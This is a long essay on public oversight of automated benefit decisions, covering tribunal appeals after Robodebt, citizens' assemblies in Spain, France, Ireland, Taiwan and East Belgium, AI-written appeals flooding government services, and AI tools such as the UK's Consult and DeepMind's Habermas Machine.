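In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration ended disability benefits for about 490,000 people, and about 200,000 of them got their benefits back on appeal. Officials rather than software made these decisions. At first, under a policy called nonacquiescence, the agency paid the individuals who won in the appeals courts but refused to apply those rulings to anyone else. But people kept winning appeals, and many states stopped carrying out the cut-offs. In 1984 Congress voted unanimously to change the rule for everyone, so that the agency generally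 had to show that a person's health had improved before ending their benefits.

A British case shows why it matters whether a ruling binds the agency. In November 2016 the Upper Tribunal decided that people whose severe distress prevented them from travelling alone could qualify for more money from Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. Upper Tribunal rulings bind the officials who decide later claims, so the government could not ignore this one as Australia had ignored Carney's. Instead, it publicly rewrote the regulations to exclude psychological distress. Another claimant challenged the new wording, and in December 2017 the High Court struck it down as discriminatory. The government accepted the ruling and began reviewing about 1.6 million claims.

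Two claimants had changed the criteria for a whole benefit and also something close to an objective, since the dispute was about which disabilities the benefit was for. The tenant could not expect as much from her tribunal if it had no power to bind the housing office in other cases.

### Duties to learn from lost cases

After Robodebt, the royal commission recommended that agencies identify important tribunal decisions and send them to senior officials, and that a new tribunal publish them. The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but ACOSS complained in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (2025) that the government had not carried out all of them.

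The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, must look for systemic issues in its cases, and its president must report them to ministers and agencies. The ministers and agencies then have three months to tell the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body, what they have done or intend to do, but they don't have to change the rule at issue. The tribunal finishes over 65,000 cases a year, and by July 2026 its president, Emilios Kyrou, had issued two notices, as he explained in *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (2026).

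The first notice came from a test case, in which both sides agree to use one person's dispute to settle a question that affects many others. Matthew Chaplin had a casual job in a grocery shop while he received youth allowance. His weekly payslips didn't match his fortnightly benefit periods, so the department often couldn't tell in which fortnight he had earned his pay. It counted the money when he received it. According to Kyrou (2024), in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, the old tribunal ruled that the law did not permit this. The department paused most similar cases, but if someone asked for a decision, it still applied its own reading of the law.

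This resembles Robodebt, but here the High Court of Australia adopted the department's reading of the law, in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026). If a law had required agencies to rewrite a rule every time they lost a challenge, the department would have had to replace a correct rule with an incorrect one.

The Administrative Review Council says in its *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) that agencies may appeal a ruling, ask for it to be suspended, or pause similar cases while they appeal. If they do none of these, the Council expects them to apply the ruling to everyone. Under that guidance, the department in charge of Robodebt would have had to appeal publicly against Carney's decisions or stop averaging incomes in 2017.

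The second notice, *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (Kyrou, 2025), describes an automated process that takes family-benefit debts out of people's tax refunds. The process does not consider hardship, or even whether the person has already agreed to a repayment plan. The tax office made about 156,000 such deductions in the 2024–25 financial year. When people went to the tribunal, the tax office sometimes reversed the deduction and they withdrew their cases, but the process continued. The agencies also argued that the tribunal had no power to review the deductions.

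This time, a member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed the pattern in appeals and reported it. The tax office conceded that the shortcomings were significant and needed urgent attention, and the Administrative Review Council opened an inquiry in November 2025. In late July 2026, the inquiry was still going on and the problem had not been solved. At the previous year's rate, the tax office would have made about 135,000 more deductions since the notice.

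A stricter law could require the housing office, after ten reversals for the same reason, either to appeal or to correct the rule and search its files for everyone else it affected. Suppose 90 of the 240 successful appeals involve loans from relatives. If the tenants who appealed are typical, about 1,500 of the 4,000 wrong stops have the same cause. An agent might make the search easier, because the office could run the corrected version on all 10,000 stopped claims and have staff check the decisions that changed.

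That would turn 90 corrections into something like 1,500, but the agent would still be instructed to maximise recovered overpayments. To tell whether that objective is at fault, the office would need to check how varied the reversals are. If most involve family loans, the agent probably has one bad rule. If they involve dozens of unrelated mistakes, nearly all of which cost tenants money, the more likely cause is an objective that gives the agent no reason to resolve doubts in tenants' favour. In that case, the duty should extend to the managers who wrote the instruction.

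### The missing figures

Published reversal rates can't settle the disagreement. PIP claimants have won around two thirds or more of their tribunal hearings for years. The department may be ignoring its losses, or it may be settling the weak cases early while claimants bring new evidence to the rest. Official figures can also measure the wrong thing. The 20% error rate cited by critics of Robodebt was the share of first-letter recipients who turned out to have no debt. It would be the true error rate only if the other 80% really owed what the department had calculated.

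Random checks, like the one in the housing office's register entry, avoid most of these problems. The Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* (2026) reports that auditors found errors in 168 of 225 randomly sampled cases (75%) in which the US Social Security Administration had considered penalising someone. Some of the errors may not have harmed the person concerned, but appeals alone could not have shown how common errors were.

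To test the defenders' theory, researchers would need random checks like this every year, sorted by type of mistake, and the reasons for every reversal. They could then see whether mistakes that tribunals repeatedly reverse become rarer than similar mistakes that nobody appeals. If wrong stops over family loans fell from 15% of all stops to 3% while other mistakes stayed as common as before, appeals would probably be the reason. Comparing tribunals whose rulings bind an agency with those whose rulings don't would help show why appeals had that effect.

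Researchers would also need every dated version of the agent's instructions and threshold, and managers' reasons for each change. In response to appeals, an office might correct its rules on loans, bank transfers and late payslips one by one, and become much more accurate each year. If the instructions still began with "maximise recovered overpayments", the appeals would have improved the agent's decisions without changing its goal.

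## Do governments act on public advice that does not bind them?

A panel of citizens can tell the housing office that its agent has the wrong objective, which most tribunals can't do. But the office can keep that objective anyway, much as Amsterdam continued with its fraud model after its Participation Council opposed it. Some theorists would therefore let panels make binding decisions. Others think panels should never have that power, and would instead require governments to respond publicly to their advice.

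### Why Lafont would not let a panel decide

Hélène Landemore would let assemblies chosen by lot make laws, but Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would be deferring to them blindly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says people defer blindly if they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information and their own interests and values. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about pensions and chooses a party that shares her values does not.

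Lafont and Landemore disagree about whether a panel's resemblance to the public is a good enough reason to defer to it. Landemore thinks a well-selected panel is so similar to the public that its judgement can stand for everyone's. Lafont replies that people disagree, so a panel that resembles all of them will disagree too. When the panel splits, she argues, someone outside it has no more reason to think the majority shares their values than to think the minority does.

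Lafont's objection goes a little too far. Suppose 65 of 100 randomly chosen people vote to keep the housing agent as it is. An outsider who knew nothing about her own leanings could expect a roughly 65% chance that she would have voted with the majority. Lafont herself accepts that someone who supports majority rule because it will usually give her what she wants is not deferring blindly. But the tenant knows something about her own leanings. If all three benefit claimants on the panel were among the 35 who voted against keeping the agent as it is, she would probably have voted against it too. The objection is therefore most convincing for the people whom the agent affects most. If the council were made up of claimants, the objection would no longer apply to the tenant but would apply to taxpayers.

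Lafont wants panels to have some power. She supports letting citizens demand a panel and sending its proposals to parliament. According to Pénigaud de Mourgues's *The Oasis and the Mirage*, she and Nadia Urbinati go further in a 2024 book. They would let a randomly chosen panel select and amend proposals for a public vote, as long as citizens start the process and make the final decision. Landemore also thinks that a system of assemblies needs referendums to be legitimate. The remaining dispute is over whether a panel's decision may take effect before anyone else has approved it.

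Pénigaud de Mourgues criticizes both sides for treating assemblies as a conceptual problem and neglecting what happens in real ones. If governments usually follow good advice, there is less need to take the risk that Lafont worries about.

### The fate of 611 Spanish proposals

The most careful evidence on how far governments adopt and carry out what a public process recommends comes from Spanish local government. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 611 proposals from 39 processes that councils in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. The processes included participatory budgets, in which residents help to decide how to spend public money, as well as strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. The study took up to 20 proposals from each process and used official records, press reports and 162 interviews to find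 out what had happened to them by 2014.

The study counted a proposal as a failure if a council formally accepted it and then did nothing. Of the 555 proposals with reliable information, councils fully carried out 36%, partly carried out or changed about 32%, and rejected or abandoned the rest. Of the 39 processes, only four had every proposal carried out in full, and only three had none.

The researchers then estimated how particular features changed a proposal's chance of full implementation, holding the others constant.

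| Comparison | Lower chance | Higher chance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges existing policy, or doesn't | 26% | 42% |
| High cost, or low cost | 24% | 49% |
| Lacks full support from politicians and officials, or has it | 17% | 46% |
| No outside funding, or some | 31% | 49% |
| Another kind of process, or participatory budgeting | 30% | 51% |
| No facilitators, consultants or good information, or all of these | 24% | 45% |

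Councils mostly adopted proposals that were cheap, familiar and already supported by their own officials. The municipality's size and wealth made no clear difference. The figure for internal support may be somewhat inflated, because officials were interviewed years later and some may have wrongly remembered supporting what their council went on to build. Proposals from well-run processes may also have been adopted more often partly because councils that already meant to act were willing to pay for such processes.

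The office would be unlikely to accept a proposal to make the housing agent count a wrongly stopped payment four times as heavily as a successful recovery. The proposal challenges existing policy and reduces the money recovered, and the managers who wrote the present instruction would probably oppose it. In the Spanish study, lack of internal support alone lowered a proposal's chance of adoption to 17%. The office would be much more likely to agree to write clearer letters.

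Participatory budgeting suggests a way around this, because a council typically commits the money before it hears what residents want. Similarly, before a panel meets, a minister could promise to adopt any threshold the panel chooses between 0.5 and 0.8. The minister would still set the range, but managers could not adopt only the advice they liked.

### Counting France's 149 proposals

France made a much bigger promise, and it is much less clear that it kept it. After the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly selected people to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The Citizens' Convention on Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron had said he would send them "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into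 regulations.

French President Emmanuel Macron later reserved the right to reject some of the Citizens' Convention for Climate's proposals. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) reports that he rejected a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble. Ministers and lobbyists then weakened or removed other proposals. Macron also abandoned a planned referendum on adding biodiversity to the constitution. In February 2021, the Convention's members rated the government three out of ten.

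Counts of the results of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate differ widely. The news site Natura Sciences published the government's own figures. Other counts come from Dimitri Courant, a political scientist who observed the convention, and European Alternatives, a campaigning organisation. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) gives the most recent count. Smith also worked on the Spanish study.

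| Who counted | Result |
|---|---|
| The government, early 2021 | 75 carried out, 71 under way |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% accepted unchanged, 37% modified, 53% rejected |
| European Alternatives, 2021 | 15 effectively carried out |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% carried out, another 51% in modified form |

The government counted 146 of the citizens' convention's 149 proposals as done or on their way. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan de la Convention citoyenne pour la transition écologique*, the president had committed himself to all but three, so the government's count included every proposal it hadn't refused outright.

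Much of the disagreement arises because governments adopt some proposals only in part. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. Macron would close only some routes where the train took less than two and a half hours. He had already announced this before the convention (Réseau Action Climat, 2020), so the convention might have changed nothing about domestic flights. The government could call the convention's proposal adopted, a researcher could call it modified, and a campaigner could call it rejected.

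The government sometimes also counted a measure as carried out when it had done something different. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the campaigners thought belonged in the 2021 budget bill. Officials had left them out but considered them wholly or partly carried out. One was support for compostable packaging, for which officials pointed to €80 million that would help local councils meet food and garden waste duties already due to begin in 2023.

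Counts of adopted proposals also depend on when they were made and which policies they covered. Only about 40 of the convention's measures were in the climate bill, while others were in decrees, the budget or the economic recovery plan. Courant counted before parliament had passed the bill, and Averchenkova and colleagues had four more years of policy to examine. Their count is the best guide to the long-term result, though it depends heavily on how much change they allowed before calling a proposal rejected. They conclude that the convention had more influence than people generally assume, and that several of its ideas were new to the political debate.

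They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. A panel on the housing agent is therefore more likely to influence the government if it asks for a threshold of 0.8 instead of "a fairer balance".

Other national climate assemblies have not clearly done better. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concludes that such assemblies have had limited influence so far, perhaps because their recommendations are hard to fit into policymaking processes. By contrast, the OECD reported in 2020 that authorities had accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of the 55 deliberative processes for which it had data. But accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, as the Spanish researchers recognised when they chose their stricter standard.

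### Ireland let everyone vote

Two of Ireland's assemblies led to changes in the constitution. The Convention on the Constitution had 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of its members supported same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. A second assembly, of 99 citizens, recommended liberalising abortion law. In 2018, 66% of voters agreed to let parliament legislate on abortion.

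The referendums largely answer Lafont's objection, because nobody had to defer to the assembly. Voters did not always follow its advice. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% of voters rejected another change that came out of the Convention, a lower minimum age for presidents. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the assembly's wording.

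It is harder to tell how much the assemblies contributed. Polls showed majorities for same-sex marriage and for a more liberal abortion law before the referendums, and politicians who feared a fight with the Catholic Church may have been glad to have an assembly propose the changes first. Landemore replies that if politicians couldn't act without an assembly, the assembly mattered. That is a fair answer on abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. However, the government accepted the Convention's proposal for a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16 and then dropped the plan.

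Courant thinks France should have committed from the start to a referendum on the convention's whole report. No country is likely to hold a referendum on whether a benefit agent's threshold should be 0.6 or 0.8, and claimants, who are 3% of the population, might not want one. For the housing agent, a recorded vote in parliament would be a more realistic way to win wider approval.

### Governments that have to answer

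Giraudet (2022), who led a team of researchers observing the French convention, called for stronger rules on how a government follows up an assembly's proposals. Such rules can require a government to respond while leaving it free to disagree. Ireland's government, for example, promised to answer each of the Irish Convention's recommendations in parliament within four months and to give a date for any referendum it accepted.

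Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can propose a policy on Join, the government's petition site. If 5,000 people support a proposal, the agencies responsible must discuss it and give a reasoned response. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes a petition by a group of women running start-ups who wanted to make menstrual cups easier to buy. Taiwan had restricted their sale, and people couldn't buy them online. The petition gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

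This was a success for people without much power, but the request was easy for the government to grant. Most proposals never get a reply. By June 2022, 289 of users' 13,853 proposals, about 2%, had reached the threshold for one. The Bertelsmann Stiftung found the government's replies generally thorough and genuine, but noted that petitioners and officials had little chance to discuss a proposal in depth.

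The foundation considers 5,000 signatures a low threshold, which it is for a country of 23.5 million. But it would be far too high for the housing agent, because even if all 4,000 tenants who wrongly lost their benefit in a year signed a petition, they would be 1,000 short. Scaled to the office's 200,000 claimants, the threshold would be about 43 signatures, which a tenants' union could collect in an afternoon.

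East Belgium, Belgium's German-speaking region, does more to check what happens to the public's advice. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent citizens' council of 24 people chosen by lot, who serve for 18 months. The council picks topics for separate citizens' assemblies, which have dealt with care, schooling for children with disabilities, and housing. Members of parliament and the responsible minister must discuss an assembly's recommendations with its members in public and give reasons for any recommendations they reject. The council then follows up on the accepted recommendations.

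France's convention dissolved after its last session, leaving campaigners and academics to argue about what the government had done with its advice. In East Belgium, someone is responsible for asking the government what it has done. The region has only about 80,000 inhabitants, so politicians may find it harder to ignore people there, although the Spanish researchers found no clear effect of population size. Parliament can still reject every recommendation, but it must explain why.

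A bland reply would satisfy most of these duties. If a panel recommended a threshold of 0.8, the housing office could write that it had "carefully balanced all interests" and leave the threshold at 0.6. A stricter duty could require the office to publish how many rightful payments it expected to stop and how much money it expected to recover at each threshold, and to say who had made the decision. The panel could check those forecasts a year later.

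### From a recommendation to a setting

Advice about an agent can be unusually easy to carry out. Macron's government needed an act of parliament to end some domestic flights, but an engineer can change an agent's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 in a minute. It can also be easy to check whether the government followed the advice. The Spanish researchers needed an average of more than four interviews per process to learn what councils had done, whereas an auditor with access to the agent's dated settings could find the new threshold at once.

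The engineer can change the threshold back to 0.6 just as quickly, and nobody outside the housing office would notice. A government that wanted to allow the French flights again would have to ask parliament, which would draw journalists' attention.

The recommendation could lose its effect even if the office never changes the threshold. Suppose the supplier installs a new risk model that gives higher scores, and a claim that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.82. The threshold is still 0.8, as the panel asked, but the agent stops the payment. The office could report in good faith that it had fully adopted the recommendation.

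A panel should therefore recommend a result, such as "no more than one stop in five should be wrong", along with the setting. An independent auditor could use random checks to test whether the agent achieves that result, even if the office has rewritten the agent. The office should also have to publish any change to the setting before it takes effect and tell whoever is following up on the recommendation.

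### A power to suspend the agent

An office that ignores a panel's advice, or quietly reverses it, might take more notice if the panel could switch off some of an agent's functions. A limited version of this power would apply if an auditor found that more than a fifth of an agent's decisions to stop payments were wrong. A council of claimants and other citizens could then suspend, for two months, the agent's authority to stop payments. The agent could still sort letters, and caseworkers could still stop payments themselves. During the two months, the minister would have to correct the agent or ask parliament to lift the suspension in a public vote.

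At its present rate, the agent would have stopped about 1,670 payments in that time, 1,000 of them correctly and 670 wrongly. If caseworkers stopped nobody and the review then identified every mistake, the 1,000 correct stops would come a month late on average. At £600 a month, that would cost the office £600,000 if it recovered none of the money, or about £900 for each of the 670 tenants who kept their rent money. Caseworkers would reduce the cost by catching some overpayments, though they would also make mistakes.

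The democratic objection is that a few unelected people would overrule a minister whom voters can remove. *Representing European citizens*, a GLOBALCIT debate about adding a randomly selected assembly to the EU's institutions, raises the question of which body would have a veto over the other. It also includes a warning that combining elections with selection by lot could produce the worst of both.

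Lafont's own reasoning partly answers the question. She accepts that courts can have strong powers in a democracy, because a legal challenge lets the losing side reopen a public argument. She opposes power that bypasses other citizens. A council that set the threshold itself would bypass them, but one that suspended the agent until parliament had voted would start the public argument she wants. For that to work, the suspension must end automatically, and the council must not be able to renew it over the same complaint.

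The practical objections are harder to answer. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers, nobody checks claims during a two-month suspension, and people committing fraud may learn to wait for a suspension. Managers could also avoid the rule by having the agent "recommend" stops that an official signs without reading, so the power would have to cover those stops too. A government can also abolish a troublesome council, as Amsterdam did, unless the law that creates it is hard to repeal.

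### How to test a duty to respond

None of this evidence shows that a duty to respond makes governments follow more advice. The government might have approved the menstrual cup petition on Join without such a duty, and governments that accept one may already be more willing to listen.

Petitions on Join could help show whether a duty to reply leads agencies to adopt more proposals. A petition with 4,900 supporters should be much like one with 5,100, but only the second obliges the government to reply. If agencies later adopted many more of the proposals just above the threshold, the duty would be the likely reason. However, petitioners know the threshold, and organised groups will push a petition from 4,900 to 5,100, so those that fall just short may have weaker campaigns behind them.

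A randomised trial would be more convincing. A government could have many local offices consult the public about their AI agents in the same way, then randomly select half of the offices to answer every recommendation publicly and with reasons. Before the consultations began, each office would submit a sealed list of the changes it already planned, so that researchers could exclude them. Two or three years later, assessors who didn't know which offices had been required to answer would check the agents' settings and results.

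The trial would need to be large. If offices without the duty fully carried out 36% of recommendations, as the Spanish councils did, researchers would need about 375 recommendations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 46%. They would need more in practice, because recommendations to the same office tend to have similar outcomes. They should also report results separately for recommendations that challenge an agent's objective, because a duty to respond could raise the overall figure even if it only led offices to rewrite more of their letters.

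## What happens when citizens use AI agents too?

A government office that has to answer every challenge may soon get many more of them. A tenant can now ask her own AI system to read the housing office's letter, find the rule on family loans and write her appeal. If thousands of people do this, tenants who would once have given up may get their money back. But the office may also fall behind and react by making appeals harder for everyone.

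### An appeal for 12p

Researchers call the effort of dealing with government "administrative burden" and divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how AI agents could reduce all three. Learning costs are the work of finding out what the rules are and whether you qualify. An agent could tell the tenant that the regulations don't count loans as income. Compliance costs come from forms, documents and deadlines. The agent could draft her letter, attach the note from her sister and remind her when the appeal is due. Psychological costs are the strain of repeated and sometimes humiliating contact with officials. The agent could wait on hold for her and explain her case to each new member of staff.

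These burdens help explain why so few people appealed in the past. An agent that checked online accounts every morning could have alerted people in Michigan to the fraud questionnaires they missed, and could have done some of the work of the overstretched case managers near Boston.

In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, described asking an agent whether the council tax band for his house was fair. It replied that the band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, but he thought that with one click, and for about 12p, it would have gathered floor areas and sale prices, written the appeal and sent it.

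If AI raised the share of wronged tenants who appeal from 10% to 50%, and 60% of those who appealed still won, 1,200 would get their benefit back instead of 240. The office's incentives would change much less, since a threshold based only on money would rise from 1.5% to about 7%.

The success rate might also fall, because chatbots give bad advice. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the German judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, gives examples from the social courts, which hear benefit disputes. Chatbots have told people who had not yet applied to the jobcentre to ask a court for an urgent order. They often fail to mention that people must register as unemployed before they can receive unemployment benefit. Some people rely on the chatbot so completely that they overlook the court's requests for documents.

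### Eighty-four possible floods

Agentic flooding occurs when AI agents strain a government service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Schmitz and colleagues looked for examples in 13 areas of government in 12 countries. They define agents broadly, including ordinary chatbots with web search.

A language model listed 2,288 government services that might be affected. The researchers kept a case only if it met three conditions: AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, evidence showed a matching change in demand, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. A language model gathered the evidence and Schmitz reviewed the results. 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified, fewer than 4% of the services on the original list.

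Officials named AI as a cause in 58 of the 84 cases, or 69%. The other 26 rest on outside sources alone. In 87% of cases, AI had written text that a person then submitted by hand, and the researchers saw no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42.

Schmitz and colleagues state that their data do not support causal claims or any estimate of how common flooding is. Many things affect demand for a service, only 25 of the cases have figures on volume over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials with a backlog may also find it convenient to blame AI. But it would be odd if so many officials in different countries had independently made the same mistake. The study is good evidence that AI is adding to the work of some services, but it can't show by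 how much.

Court records show a similar trend. Futurism (2026) reports on a study of millions of American records, which found that the share of lawsuits filed without a lawyer (excluding those filed by prisoners) rose from a long-run average of 11% to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. The researchers believe chatbots are the main reason.

### What rose by 55%

Urgent applications to the social courts in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, rose by 55% in 2025, according to the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. The study's most striking example, which relies on the same article in a legal magazine, wrongly gives this as the rise in the total caseload of some German social courts, which the courts largely blamed on AI. Ordinary claims in the state rose by only 9%, to 66,308, and were still well below the 86,638 of 2019, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen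 vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). In Berlin, claims and urgent applications together rose by 15.6%, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026).

*Pressebericht 2025* (2026), from Sozialgericht Duisburg, a social court in the state, records 1,080 urgent applications, up from 705 the year before. The increase began in the second half of the year, and many of the applicants had no lawyer. The court thinks people are using free AI tools to get past language barriers and the shortage of specialist lawyers. A Bundestag paper (2026) confirms the shortage, putting the number of specialist lawyers in social law at about 1,600, against more than 11,300 in employment law. Asked in the same paper about other kinds of court, the federal government said it had no concrete evidence of a current rise in AI-written filings.

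Judges in Duisburg complain of extremely long submissions and arguments based on invented rulings. Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of more than 4,000 pages to German social courts. The Duisburg court still coped. Urgent cases took 1.65 months on average, compared with 1.6 the year before, and ordinary cases got faster, though the backlog grew by 4.4%. The court wants to handle such filings more efficiently without restricting access to justice.

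### Who loses under each response

Governments can suppress demand or raise their capacity to meet it. They had made it harder to submit requests in 14 of the 84 cases, made small changes to the service in 13 and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

| Response | Example | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a fee | Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests | People with little money |
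| Block or limit submissions | Japanese authorities blocked comments on an energy plan by IP address, which identifies an internet connection | People who share a connection, for example in a library |
| Require a visit in person | The housing office accepts appeals only at its counter | Disabled people, carers and shift workers |
| Cut the benefit or narrow eligibility | US poverty assistance in the 1990s | Everyone who relies on it |
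| Replace letters with structured forms | The housing office offers a list of reasons for appealing | People whose reason is not on the list |
| Process requests with AI | Brazil uses AI to detect fake medical certificates | People whose genuine evidence the AI rejects |

A fee is quick to introduce, but it deters people with little money rather than people with weak cases. A fraudster who hopes to keep £600 a month would pay £50 to appeal, while a tenant who has just lost her rent money might be unable to. Refunding the fee to winners would not help her, because she would still have to find £50 when she appeals.

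Fees for freedom-of-information requests would also make it harder to contest an agent's objective. A tenants' union may have to file one to get the housing agent's instructions and error rate. Australia was responding to a wave of AI-written requests, but the union would also have to pay a fee charged to everyone.

Raising capacity is better for claimants but costs more, and redesigning a service can take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments caught unprepared to fall back on fees and limits. Some governments also budget on the assumption that many entitled people will never claim. If agents helped all of them to claim, a minister might cut the benefit, and people who had always claimed it would receive less.

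Some measures would ease the burden on courts without making it much harder for people to bring a case. The German judges propose an online route with human assistance for claimants. A page limit would also be fairer than a fee, as long as courts could make exceptions, because claimants who used a chatbot to write 400 pages can use it to cut them to four.

### Appeals and opinions

An appeal decides whether one person has a right to something. If the tenant's sister really lent her £400, it makes no difference whether the tenant, a lawyer or a chatbot wrote the letter, or how many other people sent similar ones. An office that gets 2,000 valid appeals has made 2,000 mistakes. It may need more staff to deal with them, but it has no grounds for treating the number itself as abuse.

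AI makes patterns in appeals harder to interpret. Ten similar complaints may point to a faulty rule, but if they all came from the same chatbot, they may only repeat its mistaken argument. The office should look for patterns in the appeals that succeed, because somebody has checked the facts in those cases.

A consultation is different because officials often treat the number of responses as a sign of what the public thinks. If 500 tenants ask the housing office for fewer wrong stops and one opponent has an agent send 5,000 differently worded objections, an official who only counts responses would conclude that 91% of the public agrees with the opponent.

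Large numbers of responses misled people before AI too. Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses to its review of the water industry in England and Wales, of which 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns. Real people may have sent all of these, but people who answer a campaign group's email don't necessarily represent the public. The Commission combined campaign answers with the rest only where the questions matched, and noted where this had increased the totals.

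Officials in Germany and Japan have responded to suspected floods of comments by dismissing them in batches. That is reasonable when the arguments are identical, but a batch can also contain the only comment from a resident who knows that the official map is wrong. The American notice-and-comment process follows a better principle, because the agency has to answer significant points however many people make them. To find out how many people hold a view, officials should survey a random sample of the public.

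### Checking who is writing

Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity checks into the services most exposed to flooding. A check lets an office limit each person to one comment or a set number of requests. It can also fill in details that the government already holds, which saves honest applicants some work. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though their quality varies greatly.

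The housing office hardly needs such a check for appeals, because each appeal concerns a decision with a case number. In a consultation, the check would stop the opponent who submits comments under 5,000 invented names, but not a campaign with 5,000 real members. It would also exclude people without a valid document or a suitable phone, including some who claim housing benefit.

Verifying commenters' identities also reduces their privacy. A tenant who has to criticise the agent under her verified name may well prefer to say nothing, because the office that receives her comment also decides whether she gets the benefits she needs to pay her rent. A separate body could confirm that she is a claimant and has not commented before, without telling the office who she is. People who can't use the online check should be able to prove their identity at a library or by post.

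### The British government's Consult tool

An office that doesn't want to turn comments away can use AI to read them. The UK government has built a tool called Consult to do this. According to *Consult*, the public record of the tool from the science and technology department (DSIT), a language model first labels each response as for or against a proposal. It then extracts topics from batches of responses, merges similar ones, rewrites them in neutral language and decides which topics each response mentions. Officials see the results as charts and can change any label.

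In an early test, Consult chose the same themes as a senior policy adviser for 62% of responses, while two other advisers did so for 70% to 73%. Later results were better. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted the water review's responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of human reviewers and 0.82 against another. The two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

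The government also says that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, because when the groups disagreed, matching either one counted as agreement.

DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and took a median of 23 seconds to check each response. At that speed, the water experts could have checked about 3,400 responses in their 22 hours, or 7% of the total. Consult is still being used for only a few live consultations, and the department plans a wider launch in 2027. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a £45,000 test in which five more English planning authorities tried a similar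 tool for consultations on local development plans.

The Scottish evaluation found that Consult's errors had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which the department calls the key driver of policy recommendations. That is reassuring about common opinions, but the ranking would barely change if one caseworker among 50,000 respondents explained that the housing agent misreads weekly wages as monthly ones. The Water Commission's experts read long submissions from companies, regulators and campaign groups individually, while a three-sentence comment from a tenant would be more likely to reach officials as part of a percentage.

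Consult can only sort the answers that the questions allow people to give, so whoever writes the questions also shapes the summary. The Commission asked people to choose their top priority for the water system from a list that did not include public ownership. Among those who chose "other" and explained why, nationalisation was the most common theme.

DSIT says the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and refers complaints to the department running the consultation. It also acknowledges an open legal question about how officials can use AI and still properly read and consider every response. At a minimum, a respondent should be able to see and correct the tool's classification of her comment. The office should publish the themes, the changes officials made to them and, with people's consent, the responses, so that a tenants' union could produce a rival summary.

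### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's test of a system that lets people judge the summary of their own views. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Members of a small group, usually five, each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. The members then rank those statements themselves and criticise the winner. The system revises it, and they vote again.

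More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals.

The researchers also measured agreement within groups as the gap between the percentages for and against a proposal. The gap grew by about eight points on average after people used the machine, but didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Human mediators seemed to bring people together in a similar way in the rounds they won, so the benefit may come from mediation itself.

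Minority views were fairly well represented. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

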